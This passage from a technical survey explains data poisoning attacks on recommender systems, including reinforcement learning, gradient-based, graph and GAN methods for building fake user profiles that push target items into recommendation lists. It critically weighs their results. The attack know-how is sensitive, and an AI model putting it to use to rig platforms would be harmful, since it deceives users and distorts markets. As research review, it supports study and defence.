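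Retraining even a local simulator after every attempt would be slow, so LOKI estimates the result with an influence function. This is a formula from statistics for how much a model's parameters would change if the training data contained one more record:

$$\Delta\hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{N}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $N$ is the number of existing records and $L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the model's loss on the new record $z$. The gradient of this loss determines which way the new record pushes the parameters. The Hessian matrix $H$ measures how quickly the loss on the existing records rises as the parameters move in each direction.

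A model that predicts a single average rating shows how this works. Suppose it has 100 ratings with an average of 3, and an attacker adds a rating of 5. With squared error as the loss, the formula predicts an increase of (5 − 3)/100, or 0.02. The true new average is 305/101, an increase of 0.0198. If the attacker adds ten such ratings, the formula predicts 0.20 and the true increase is 0.18. The estimate becomes less accurate as the number of fake records grows.

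A recommender with 64 numbers for each of 22,363 users and 12,101 items has about 2.2 million parameters, so its Hessian has nearly 5 trillion entries. Zhang and colleagues used a standard approximation that avoids writing the matrix out. They then converted the change in parameters into a change in the target items' scores, which they used as the reward.

At each step, LOKI's agent chooses a group of items, and the attack draws an item at random from that group. One group contains the target items, another contains all the items the intended audience has already chosen, and the rest are clusters of similar items. The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward after each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another one at random.

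Zhang and colleagues tested LOKI on Amazon reviews of beauty products, targeting 20 users, and compared it with attacks that fill fake profiles with random or popular items. On average, the share of those users who saw target items in their top 10 was more than eight times as high with LOKI as with the better of the other two methods. However, against FPMC, a model that considers the order of purchases, the share was only 5.5%, or about one of the 20 users. The attack used about 670 fake accounts, equal to 3% of real users, with 15 actions each. This added about 10,000 records to a dataset of 146,000, which is a lot of false data for an attack on 20 users.

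The victim model may also have been familiar to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues say they hid it from the attacker, but they describe the simulator as a combination of all the methods. The experiment had only two victim models, BPR matrix factorization and FPMC. If the simulator contained both, the attacker had trained against a copy of the victim.

LOKI avoids live feedback, but the attacker must know every user's full activity history. Agate, Lo Re and colleagues at the University of Palermo criticised this assumption in *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO* (2025). They also argued that LOKI's use of the Hessian requires too much computation for deep models such as transformers. Their attack combines a simulator with CopyAttack's idea of copying user profiles from another site. CopyAttack's developers had made a similar change in *Adversarial Attacks for Black-Box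 Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-Domain User Profiles* (2023), which adds signals from a surrogate model trained on the source site's data.

The Palermo attack first reduces the number of users the agent has to consider. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Two users count as similar if they chose the same target item, and as dissimilar if their histories have nothing in common. A clustering step then finds the group around users who chose the target items, and the method adds other users who are close to that group. The agent can therefore consider a wider variety of users than in CopyAttack, which excludes anyone who has not chosen the target item.

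A PPO agent then selects people from this pool and edits their profiles by adding an item, removing one or changing a rating. The reward is the percentage change in the target item's hit ratio on a simple matrix factorization model used as a surrogate. Training ran in 15 parallel copies of this environment for 100,000 steps each. Each copy reset every 4,000 steps, so the agent made 1.5 million edits over 375 attempts.

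Agate and colleagues used data from MovieLens and Netflix. Against NeuMF, fake profiles equal to 3% of users gave an HR@10 of about 0.25. Linking the target to popular items gave 0.095, and injecting random profiles gave 0.02. The gain is substantial, and the surrogate was much simpler than the victim. However, Agate and colleagues did not include CopyAttack or PoisonRec in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether the contrastive step improves on earlier learned attacks. They also present realistic profiles as an advantage but leave detectability tests to future work.

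Their account of the feedback is also inconsistent. They write that the agent interacts only with the surrogate, but they also describe a final phase in which it observes the real target's recommendations and updates its policy. The attack would be much easier to carry out if the agent needed only the surrogate and not repeated access to the target as well.

### Spy accounts and a deep Q-network

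Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to direct feedback in *DRLAttack*. Like LOKI, their attack uses a deep Q-network, but the agent chooses individual items. To keep the choice manageable, the agent picks from a limited set of items similar to the target, mixed with ordinary items to make the profiles less conspicuous. For implicit feedback, the attack measures the similarity of two items by dividing the number of users who chose both by the number who chose at least one. If two artists have 60 and 40 listeners and share 20 of them, their similarity is 20/80, or 0.25.

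The network splits its estimate for each action into two parts:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

$V$ is the value of the current state, $A$ is the extra value of a particular action, and the last term subtracts the average of $A$ over all possible actions. If three possible clicks have expected rewards of 5, 4 and 3, the state has a value of 4 and the clicks have extra values of +1, 0 and −1. The network can then learn that a half-finished profile is promising without trying every item that might come next. It also stores up to 10,000 past steps and trains most often on those whose outcomes it predicted badly.

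In the white-box version, the attacker can run the victim's algorithm and read real users' recommendation lists. On MovieLens-100K, with 943 users and a BPR victim, fake accounts equal to 1% of users gave an HR@10 of 0.009. The best rule-based attack, which mixed similar and random items, gave 0.003. The test measured a single target item on 637 users, so the difference is between about six users and about two. The comparison also lacks a figure for the model without an attack, so some of those users may have seen the item anyway.

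In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the lists of 30 spy accounts, half of which imitate active users and half inactive ones. The reward takes account of position as well as presence:

$$R = \sum_{i \in \text{spies}} \bigl(\text{hit}_i + K - \text{position}_i\bigr)$$

Positions count from 0, and an item outside the list gets position $K$. In a top-10 list, first place therefore earns 11 points, last place earns 2, and an absent item earns nothing. The agent also uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the clicks in order. With fake accounts equal to 1% of users, the agent reached an HR@10 of 0.16 on MovieLens-100K. A version with the same reward but no LSTM reached 0.06, and the best rule-based attack reached 0.03.

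The black-box score of 0.16 is about 18 times the white-box score, although the black-box attacker knows less. The difference probably comes from the users tested rather than from better learning. The white-box test counted hits among real users, and the black-box test used 100 invented users whose histories imitate real ones. The black-box scores can be used to compare the variants with each other, but they don't show how many real users would see the target item.

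### What the feedback costs

All of these attacks are described as black-box. Most don't need the victim's code or parameters, but they do need repeated observations of the victim, a simulator with suitable data, or both.

| Attack | Fake profiles injected | Accounts used to read results | Feedback during learning | Victim model during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyAttack | 30 | 50 | 10 readings in one pass through the budget | Fixed |
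| KGAttack | 75 | 50 | 25 readings | Fixed or retrained |
| DRLAttack, black-box, MovieLens-100K | 9 to 94 | 30 | One reading per round | Retrained each round |
| LOKI | About 670 | None in training | Estimates from a simulator | Not used |
| Palermo framework | Up to 5% of users | Unclear | 1.5 million steps on a surrogate | Unclear |

When the victim retrains on the fake profiles during learning, KGAttack needs fewer retrainings than DRLAttack. Its agent learns while it uses up its budget of 75 accounts, so those accounts include its early mistakes. The agent gets 25 readings, and a victim model such as NeuMF would have to retrain before each one for the reading to reflect the new profiles. At one retraining a day, attacking a single target item would take about 25 days, which is slow but feasible. The agent has little to learn from, though, because each reading is a single number for three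 profiles of 16 items, or about 48 choices.

CopyAttack has even less information. Its Flixster tree contains 2,163 policy networks, and 30 selections can pass through at most 61 of them. Either the agent trained over many passes, each needing a fresh copy of the victim, or most of the networks kept their random starting values.

DRLAttack needs many training rounds, probably several hundred, because its Q-network learns from a copy of itself that updates only once every 100 rounds. If the recommender retrained once a day, 300 rounds would take ten months. In an experiment, the agent can also withdraw a failed batch of fake clicks and start the next round from clean data. On a live service, old fake clicks would stay in the data and affect every later measurement unless the operator removed them. Real users would also keep clicking, so the hit ratio would change for reasons unrelated to the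 attack.

The attack budget usually leaves out the accounts that the attacker uses to observe recommendations. With a budget of 1% on MovieLens-100K, DRLAttack injects nine fake profiles and observes their effect through 30 spy accounts, so the attacker controls more than 4% of accounts. The spy accounts have invented histories, which also enter the training data. *DRLAttack* reports higher hit ratios with more spy accounts, so some of the improvement comes from accounts that the budget doesn't count.

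The reward may also be unavailable. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned whether the target item ranked in the top 20 of 100 candidates for each spy. A real service shows its best items from the whole catalogue, and an attacker cannot ask it to rank one obscure film against 99 others. The target would usually be missing from a real top-10 list even after a small improvement, so the agent's reward would stay at zero. If 0.9% of users saw the item, as in DRLAttack's white-box test, 30 typical spies would all miss it about 76% of the time. DRLAttack's position bonus cannot help, because it applies only once the item is on the list.

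Graph models like PinSage are the most plausible source of quick feedback because they can include new accounts without retraining. For other models, Zhang and colleagues' objection to training on a live service still applies, and the practical alternative is to simulate the service with a surrogate model. No platform would allow 1.5 million training steps, but an attacker can run them against a surrogate on their own computer. Building a good surrogate takes enough data, however. LOKI needs every user's history, and the Palermo framework needs data from a similar site with many of the same items.

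Access to the victim system remains a limitation in newer work. *AlignPoison* (2026) describes an attack on generative recommenders, which produce an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. The attacker must query the victim enough to discover which opening pieces to exploit, and the paper leaves open whether the attack could work with less access.

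## GTA and other attacks optimized through a surrogate model

A reinforcement learning agent can use a surrogate model to test fake profiles one after another, but it gets only one number from each attempt. An attacker who can differentiate the surrogate gets a number for every possible click, which shows whether a little more of that click would help or hurt the target item. With 60 fake accounts and the 3,706 films in the full MovieLens-1M dataset, one calculation gives 222,360 numbers.

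The attacker trains the surrogate on the real data and a table of fractional fake clicks, differentiates the attack loss with respect to each entry in the table, and moves each entry a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. They then convert the entries back into clicks, retrain the surrogate, and repeat.

*Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Li, Di and Chen, 2022) converts an optimized entry into a click only if it exceeds a threshold and is among the account's $N$ largest. Suppose the budget allows two fillers per account. If an account's optimized entries are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 alone would produce three clicks, which is one too many. Keeping the two largest entries solves that, but without a threshold, an account with entries of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.04 would have its 0.05 turned into a full click.

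### Tracing the gradient back through training

Differentiation is the hard step, because a fake click usually affects real users only by changing how the model trains. Tang and colleagues write the gradient as the sum of a direct effect and an effect through training:

$$\nabla_{\hat X} L_{\text{atk}} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \hat X}}_{\text{trained model held fixed}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}}_{\text{through training}}$$

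In ordinary matrix factorization, fake clicks have no direct effect on a real user's score, because they do not appear in the dot product that produces it. An attacker who treated the trained model as fixed would conclude that fake clicks make no difference.

To calculate how fake clicks affect the trained model, the attacker unrolls training, which means saving the model's parameters after every step and applying the chain rule backwards from the last step to the first. Suppose a model has a single parameter $h$, the target item's score. A real user who hasn't clicked the item pulls $h$ towards 0, and a fake account pulls it towards $x$, the strength of its click. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, each training step replaces $h$ with $0.8h + 0.1x$. If the attacker traces only the last step, raising $x$ by 1 appears to raise the score by 0.1. Tracing the last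 five steps gives 0.34, and tracing a long training run from start to finish gives the true answer, 0.5. A short trace only underestimates the effect in this example, but in a real recommender it can underestimate the effect of some clicks more than others, which may lead the attacker to choose the wrong fillers.

Tang and colleagues found that four earlier optimization attacks had ignored the effect of fake clicks through training. One was the 2016 attack by Li, Wang and colleagues on factorization models. It got a usable gradient from alternating least squares, a training method that solves for all item embeddings at once while holding the user embeddings fixed. The solution is a formula that contains the clicks, so the attacker can differentiate it directly, but the derivative misses how the user embeddings shift in response.

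Because full unrolling takes so much memory, Tang and colleagues also tried tracing only the end of training. In their synthetic test with 900 real users, the target item's HR@10 was 0.568 when they traced all 100 steps and 0.368 when they traced only the last 5. The shorter trace therefore achieved about 65% of the result with 5% of the extra memory and time. They warned that this ratio could be quite different for other datasets and surrogates.

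Tang and colleagues also designed ItemAE, a surrogate whose direct effect is not zero. This item-based autoencoder takes the list of everyone who clicked an item, compresses it into a few numbers and reconstructs a score for each user from them. The fake clicks are part of the input, so the attacker gets a gradient without any unrolling. On the synthetic data, adding many unrolled steps made the ItemAE attack much stronger, but unrolling all 100 was not the best setting. They suspect that a little noise in the gradient helps the search avoid poor solutions. On the Gowalla check-in data, unrolling a tenth of the steps mostly gave ItemAE no advantage over the direct effect alone.

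The evidence that accurate gradients help is therefore good for WRMF, the weighted factorization model, and mixed for ItemAE. The Gowalla comparison for WRMF also changed two things at once, since the stronger attack trained its surrogate by gradient descent and unrolled the training, while the weaker one used alternating least squares without unrolling.

Later researchers call Tang and colleagues' method RevAdv and use it as a baseline. When Xie and colleagues re-ran it on MovieLens-1M in 2026, it raised HR@10 by 32% on WRMF, its own surrogate, and by 16% to 22% on three other models.

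### Reading fake profiles off a poisoned model

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) does not calculate this gradient. The victim model, NeuMF, takes user and item numbers as input, and gradients cannot pass through these discrete labels. If attackers vary the fake ratings instead, they must retrain the network after every small change, perhaps thousands of times per account. Predictions from a network trained on sparse data also vary between runs, which can hide the effect of a small change.

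In the attack usually called DLAttack, Huang and colleagues train a "poison model", a copy of the recommender that already behaves as if the attack had succeeded, and use its predictions to build the fake profiles. A recommender gives high scores to items the user has probably chosen, so if the poison model scores a film highly for a fake user, a fake profile containing that film is consistent with the result the attacker wants.

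The attack builds one account at a time. A new account starts with only the target item, and the poison model trains normally on all the data so far. Training then continues with an added loss for each real user who has not rated the target:

$$l_u = \max\Bigl\{\min_{i \in L_u} \ln \hat y_{ui} - \ln \hat y_{ut},\; -\kappa\Bigr\}$$

Here $L_u$ is the user's recommendation list, $\hat y_{ui}$ is the predicted score of item $i$, and $t$ is the target. If the last item on the list scores 0.30 and the target scores 0.15, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss would reach its minimum as soon as the target's score matched the last item's. Huang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1, so the loss keeps falling until the target scores about 2.7 times as high as the last item. This leaves a margin in case the victim differs from the poison model. They also keep the ordinary recommendation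 loss, because a model that recommended the target to everyone but predicted nothing else correctly would not behave like a working recommender.

The attacker then multiplies each score predicted for the fake user by the item's selection probability and keeps the 30 items with the highest products as fillers. Each time an item serves as a filler, its selection probability shrinks by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, a film predicted at 0.80 drops to 0.72 after one use, below an unused film at 0.75. This spreads the fillers over more items and links the target to more of the catalogue.

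On Last.fm, a music dataset with 701 users after filtering, Huang and colleagues used a shrinking factor of 0.3, which spread the fillers widely. With fake accounts equal to 5% of users, no artist appeared as filler more than twice, so the roughly 1,050 filler slots covered at least about a third of the 1,594 artists. The shrinking factor may have shaped these profiles as much as the model's predictions did.

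In the white-box test on MovieLens-100K, fake accounts equal to 1% of users raised HR@10 for randomly chosen targets from 0.25% to 0.46%, compared with 0.34% for random fillers. Among 943 users, that is a rise from about two people to about four. With 5% fake accounts, HR@10 reached 1.51%. It reached only 0.64% when profiles no longer had to contain the target item, so most of the gain seems to come from the click on the target. But Huang and colleagues also switched off the shrinking factor in that test, which may explain part of the drop.

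On MovieLens-1M, DLAttack reached an HR@10 of 0.92% when the attacker had only 30% of the ratings, close to the 0.99% it reached with all of them. But the attack takes considerable computation. A budget of 5% meant about 300 fake accounts, and even generating them five at a time took Huang and colleagues about 60 rounds of training.

### GTA: making the target resemble a favourite

DLAttack uses the same loss for every real user who has not rated the target. In *Revisiting Data Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed GTA, an attack that starts from what each user wants. According to the 2024 survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues, GTA estimates each user's intent by predicting the item they would like most, then adjusts the target item to resemble these favourites.

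In an embedding model, moving the target item towards a user's favourite raises the target's score for that user. Suppose a user at (1.0, 0.2) has a favourite at (0.9, 0.3), which scores 0.96, and the target is at (0.1, 0.5), which scores 0.20. Moving the target halfway to the favourite raises its score to 0.58. For another user at (−0.8, 0.3), the same move lowers the target's score from 0.07 to −0.28. One item cannot resemble everybody's favourite, so a method of this kind has to prioritise some users over others.

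An attacker who controls only fake accounts also cannot edit the target item. In a system that learns from clicks, any resemblance between the target and the favourites has to come from the fake profiles, for example from accounts that choose both. GTA is therefore similar to the segment attack, but it uses a model's predictions instead of a hand-picked list of an audience's favourite films.

GTA shares its initials with an unrelated method that plants backdoors in graph neural networks, which means training them to misbehave when a hidden pattern appears. The GTA described here is not a graph attack.

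*ARLib*, an open-source attack library by Ma, Wang and Li, labels GTA "black-box" and DLAttack "white-box". It also labels the random attack "black-box", although that attack needs no information about users. GTA's attacker needs at least some data on what users have chosen in order to predict each user's favourite item.

In the more recent *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a similar resemblance between the target and a single "trigger item" that is easier to promote than the target. They choose the trigger by running one round of optimization on each candidate and picking the one whose attack loss falls most. They then optimize the fake profiles to promote the trigger, and include the target alongside it so that the model learns to associate the two.

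Mao and colleagues tested this with far fewer accounts than most earlier studies. On Amazon book data with a WRMF victim, fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users gave the target an HR@20 of 1.14%, while the closest competing attack never got it into a top-20 list. With half as many accounts, HR@20 was 0.38%. These hit rates are low, but they suggest that promoting the target indirectly can work when the same number of accounts fails to promote it directly.

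### DADA: giving easy users more weight

Li, Di and Chen had already proposed a different way to choose users. Their attack, DADA, gives more weight to users who are already close to having the target recommended to them. They developed it in response to a problem they found in RevAdv and other gradient attacks.

RevAdv's loss for each user is the negative logarithm of the target item's share of that user's scores. The slope of this loss with respect to the target's score has a size of 1 minus the share, so it is 0.70 when the share is 30% and 0.99 when the share is 1%. The users least interested in the target therefore have the most influence on the fake profiles. The slope also stays above zero after the target enters a user's list, so the optimization keeps pushing to raise its score for that user.

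Li, Di and Chen split the MovieLens-100K users into easy, medium and difficult groups according to how high one randomly chosen target item ranked for them. RevAdv's gradients were larger for the more difficult groups, but HR@50 rose only marginally among medium and difficult users.

DADA replaces the loss with an objective to maximise. For a user whose list does not yet contain the target, one part of it is

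$$-\ln(1 - b\,s_u)$$

where $s_u$ is the target's score for that user and $b$ is a positive constant. The slope is $b/(1 - b s_u)$, which grows with the score. If $b$ is 1, a user at 0.8 has a slope of 5 and a user at 0.1 has a slope of 1.1, so the easier user counts about 4.5 times as much. Once the target is in the list, the term becomes zero and the user stops influencing the profiles.

Used alone, this term could concentrate the whole attack on one group with similar tastes. Li, Di and Chen found that RevAdv already had this problem. When they divided the users into three communities, its fake accounts clustered in one of them, and HR@50 rose clearly only there. DADA therefore adds a diversity term,

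$$\sigma\bigl(b'(\Delta s_u - c)\bigr)$$

where $\Delta s_u$ is how far the attack has raised the target's score for the user, $c$ is the smallest such change among all users, $b'$ is another positive constant, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the BPR loss. This function is steepest at zero, so the users whom the attack has moved least get the most weight. In the test with three communities, adding the term to RevAdv raised HR@50 in all three.

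The two terms can pull in opposite directions, because a difficult user whose score has hardly moved gets little weight from one and a lot from the other. A constant sets the balance between them. The combination still did better than either term alone in tests with a WRMF victim and fake accounts equal to 1% of users:

| Attack | HR@10, MovieLens-100K | HR@10, MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.01% | 1.95% |
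| RevAdv | 10.17% | 2.27% |
| DADA, diversity term only | 10.78% | 2.36% |
| DADA, easy-user term only | 11.45% | 2.53% |
| DADA, both terms | 12.20% | 2.86% |

On MovieLens-100K, RevAdv reached about 11 more users than no attack at all, and DADA about 30 more.

GTA uses information about users' favourites to decide what the target should resemble, while DADA leaves that to the gradient and uses information about users to change how much each one counts. Other research supports the idea that users differ in how easy they are to influence. The survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues describes UBA, an attack that divides its fake accounts according to these differences because treating all users alike wastes part of the budget. On the defence side, *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) reports that protecting all users equally can leave vulnerable users exposed and worsen recommendations for the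 rest. Shams and Leith (2023) found that an attacker can easily target a particular cluster of users in a matrix factorization system, and that some items are more susceptible than others.

### Progress, or easy hits?

HR@K counts a user only if the target item is in their top $K$. If the target ranks 12th for one user and 900th for another, moving it up two places for the first user adds a hit at $K = 10$, but moving it up 800 places for the second does not. RevAdv's loss improves in both cases, whereas DADA's objective favours the first. Part of DADA's lead therefore comes from optimizing an objective closer to HR@K.

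The lead is still meaningful, because an attacker also wants the item to appear in people's lists. The users who are easiest to reach are probably also the most likely to buy. An attacker with only nine fake accounts on MovieLens-100K can reasonably give up on people who would never watch the film.

DADA also raised target items that started well below the top 10. On MovieLens-1M, it increased HR@100 from 19.1% to 27.5%, a relative increase of 44%, close to the 47% at $K = 10$. On MovieLens-100K, the relative increase fell from 35% at $K = 10$ to 16% at $K = 100$, but more than half of the users in that dataset already had a target item in their top 100 before the attack.

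It is harder to tell how many of the new hits would have happened anyway. Recommenders usually remove an item once the user has chosen it, so a film in 12th place may reach the top 10 after the user has watched two of those above it. In that case, the attack only makes the recommendation appear earlier. The experiments measure one set of recommendations after training, so they can't distinguish these earlier recommendations from ones that would never have appeared without the attack. Following users through several rounds of recommendations would help to separate the two.

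Li, Di and Chen count hits in a way that also makes easy targets valuable. They promote five items at once and count a user as a hit if any of the five is recommended to that user. Suppose one fairly popular item already reaches 8% of users and the other four reach nobody. If an attack raises the popular item to 11% and does nothing for the others, the reported hit ratio rises by 3 percentage points, but the average increase across the five items is only 0.6 points. A seller with one obscure product would care about the result for that product.

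DADA's results also don't show how much of the gain comes from favouring easy users. The easy-user term also makes the attack ignore users whose lists already contain the target, and some of the improvement may come from not wasting effort on them. Neither of DADA's partial versions tests an attack that ignores these users but treats all others equally.

Studies also disagree on which items are easy to promote. Tang and colleagues concluded that unpopular items are harder, while Huang and colleagues reported larger increases for unpopular targets than for random ones. Much of the disagreement depends on whether gains are measured as the number of users added or as a multiple of the starting value. With WRMF as both surrogate and victim on Gowalla, Tang and colleagues' attack raised HR@50 for five of the most popular places from 10.1% to 14.1%, an increase of 39%. For five places from the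 less popular half of the catalogue, HR@50 rose from 0.05% to 1.8%, about 37 times the original value. Out of Gowalla's 13,100 users, the popular places gained about 510 and the unpopular ones about 230.

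## Attackers that use the graph of users and items

The gradient attacks described so far represent interactions as a table. Models such as LightGCN use a graph instead, in which a fake account is a new node and the attacker chooses its profile by choosing which edges connect it to items.

Researchers use "graph-based attack" in two senses. It can mean an attack on a graph-based recommender, such as the 2018 attack that the survey by Wang and colleagues lists as GraphAttack. It can also mean an attack that uses a graph network to write fake profiles, whatever the victim model. GOAT, a 2021 attack, belongs mainly to the second kind, because three of the four victim models in its experiments do not use a graph.

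### Random walks and the 580-fold gain

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender that ranks items by random walk. To find films for Ana, the system starts a walker at her node. At each step, the walker jumps back to Ana with probability $c$ or otherwise moves along an edge, favouring edges with higher ratings. Over a long walk, the share of time spent at each node settles to a fixed value:

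$$p_u = (1-c)\,Q\,p_u + c\,e_u$$

Here $p_u$ lists these shares for user $u$, $Q$ holds the probability of each move, and $e_u$ is 1 at the user's own node and 0 elsewhere. The system recommends the items with the largest shares among those the user has not rated.

Suppose all ratings are equal and the graph is a single chain: target, fake account, filler, Ana, second film, Ben. A walker starting from Ana has a 1/8 chance of reaching the target in three moves, because at each step it has two neighbours to choose from and only one leads towards the target. With $c$ at 0.3, the value Fang and colleagues used, there is also a 30% chance of jumping back to Ana at each step, which lowers the chance of reaching the target in three moves to about 4%. If 200 people had rated the filler instead of two, the walker would move from the filler to the fake account only once in 200 times, and the chance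 would be about 0.04%.

This recommender has no trained parameters, so the attacker doesn't have to trace a gradient back through training. Fang and colleagues differentiated the equation itself with respect to the weight $w$ of a possible fake edge:

$$\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w} = (1-c)\left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial w}\,p_u + Q\,\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w}\right)$$

The unknown derivative appears on both sides, and the attacker can find it by substituting estimates repeatedly until they stop changing.

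The attack builds one fake account at a time. It lets the weight of the account's edge to each item vary between 0 and the highest rating, and minimises

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_u \sum_{i \in L_u} g(p_{ui} - p_{ut}), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

where $L_u$ is the user's recommendation list, $t$ is the target, and the outer sum covers real users who have not rated the target. The first term keeps the weights small, because the account may rate only a few items. In the second term, an item counts for nearly 1 if it is far ahead of the target and nearly 0 if it is far behind. With $b$ at 0.01, an item that leads by 0.02 adds 0.88 and one that trails by 0.02 adds 0.12. The function is steepest where the two are level, so users who narrowly miss the target have the most influence on the profile. DADA later gave extra weight to such users for the same reason.

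The ten items with the largest weights become the fillers. Fang and colleagues drew each filler's rating from a distribution fitted to that item's real ratings, as in the average attack, rather than using the weights as ratings, because the weights are only approximate. They gave the target the highest rating. The optimization therefore determines only which fillers are used.

They tested the attack on Amazon Instant Video (5,073 users) and MovieLens-100K. The table gives HR@10 for unpopular targets, which have at most five ratings.

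| Data | Fake accounts | No attack | Random attack | Average attack | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Video | 1% | 0.01% | 3.17% | 3.23% | 5.76% |
| Amazon Video | 5% | 0.01% | 25.00% | 25.54% | 28.45% |
| MovieLens-100K | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.42% |
| MovieLens-100K | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.31% |

Fang and colleagues describe the first row as an improvement of around 580 times. The average target went from reaching about half a user to reaching about 292. The starting value is so close to zero that, because of rounding, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 380 to 1,150. The random attack also achieves a gain of more than 300 times, so it is better to compare the learned attack's 5.76% with the average attack's 3.23%, a lead of 78%. With 5% fake accounts, that lead shrinks to 11%.

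On MovieLens-100K, the learned attack was the only one of the three that got an unpopular film recommended to anyone, and it reached only 0.42% of users, or about four people. Fang and colleagues suspect that Amazon Video is easier to attack because its data is sparser, and the way the random walk works supports this. The average Amazon item has 4.5 ratings, so a walker that reaches even a random filler has a good chance of moving on to the fake account. The average MovieLens film has 59 ratings, so choosing the right fillers matters more.

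Adding fillers did not reliably raise the hit ratio. On MovieLens-100K it fell as profiles grew longer, while on Amazon Video it rose and then fluctuated. Fang and colleagues left the explanation to future work. One possibility is that each filler gives the walker another way into the fake account but also another way out that misses the target.

The learned attack's advantage also depended on the targeted recommender using the graph. When Fang and colleagues replaced the random-walk recommender with matrix factorization on Amazon Video, the learned attack and the random attack both reached about 41% with 1% fake accounts.

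### How a fake edge spreads through a graph network

LightGCN and similar models use weighted averaging instead of a random walker, but the influence of a fake edge spreads in much the same way. We can trace this in the chain above by tracking how much of the target's initial embedding each node receives through LightGCN's layers.

| Layer | Node the target's embedding reaches | Share if the filler has 2 users | Share if the filler has 200 users |
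|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake account | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Filler | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| 3 | Ana | 0.18 | 0.0018 |

Multiplying LightGCN's edge weights along the whole path gives the share that reaches Ana:

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{fake}}\; n_{\text{filler}}\; \sqrt{n_{\text{target}}\; n_{\text{Ana}}}}$$

where each $n$ is a node's number of edges. The filler divides the signal by $\sqrt{n_{\text{filler}}}$ when it receives it and again when it passes it on. A filler with 100 times as many users therefore cuts Ana's share to a hundredth, although the signal then reaches 199 real users instead of one. Long fake profiles have a similar cost, because the fake account's own number of edges is also in the denominator.

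The target's embedding does not reach Ben within three layers. His score for the target can still change slightly, because the target's final embedding now contains some of Ana's embedding, and Ben's does too.

As with PinSage, the fake edge can take effect as soon as the service recomputes its averages, before any retraining. Retraining then changes the starting embeddings too. Contrastive graph recommenders add another term to the training loss, and a later attack, CLeaR, exploits that term.

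### Generators that imitate real users

Attackers who use a graph network to write profiles usually place it inside a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces fake examples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)\bigr]$$

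Here $x$ is a real profile and $G(z)$ is a fake one made from the input $z$. The second term is −2.3 if the discriminator gives a fake profile a 90% chance of being real, and −0.1 if it gives a 10% chance. The generator therefore improves by making its profiles more convincing, and the discriminator improves by telling real profiles from fake ones.

*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested a GAN that generates whole profiles from random noise, an approach Christakopoulou and Banerjee had proposed earlier. The GAN's objective does not include promoting a target item. Against a matrix factorization model on MovieLens-100K, it reached an HR@10 of 0%, compared with 17.9% for the average attack.

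The AUSH attack uses a real user's profile as a template. For MovieLens-100K, it copies 90 of that user's ratings as fillers. The generator then adds ratings for three selected films, chosen from the frequently rated films in the target's genre, and the attacker gives the target five stars. Two further losses guide the generator. A reconstruction loss keeps the new ratings close to the template user's own ratings of the selected films, and a "shilling loss" pushes them towards five stars, so that the profile resembles those of people who like these films. If the attacker fixed all the filler ratings at one star and the selected ratings at five, AUSH would become the segment attack.

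With 50 fake profiles, equal to about 5% of the number of real users, AUSH's advantage over the average attack depended heavily on the victim model. AUSH reached 18.5% on the matrix factorization model, barely ahead of the average attack. On a user-based autoencoder, it reached 20.1%, compared with 2.3% for the average attack. On an item-based autoencoder, the average attack did slightly better, with 10.3% to AUSH's 9.9%.

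The generator sets only three of the 94 ratings in each of these profiles, so the copied fillers may matter more than the GAN. AUSH reached 16.8% in a second test on the item-based autoencoder, a test that also included obscure targets. Choosing fillers with high average ratings instead of random ones from the template raised this to 22.4%. Removing the discriminator also raised it, to 18.5%.

*Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), introduced a successor, Leg-UP. It replaces the reconstruction loss with the attack loss of Tang and colleagues, measured on a WRMF surrogate. The generator therefore learns to raise the target's score directly, although Leg-UP traces only the surrogate's last training step to save memory.

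Leg-UP also learns separate thresholds for converting each fake user's preferences into stars during training. A preference of 0.85 might mean five stars from an easy-going user and four from a picky one. AUSH rounded all users' preferences in the same way after training, which could undo part of the optimization. Since a jump from four stars to five has no useful gradient, Leg-UP approximates the jump with three connected straight lines when it computes the gradient.

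Leg-UP had the highest HR@10 in 30 of 42 combinations of dataset and victim model. The segment attack came first in eight, and Tang and colleagues' attack in two. Against NeuMF, however, the older reconstruction loss gave a higher hit ratio than the direct attack loss on all three datasets where Lin and colleagues compared the two.

The discriminator often weakened the attack in Leg-UP too. Without it, HR@10 against NeuMF on MovieLens-100K rose from 18% to 56%, though a detector caught 46% of the fake accounts instead of 36%. But on an Amazon dataset of car products, removing it lowered the hit ratio for all six victims. None of the victims in either study was a graph network.

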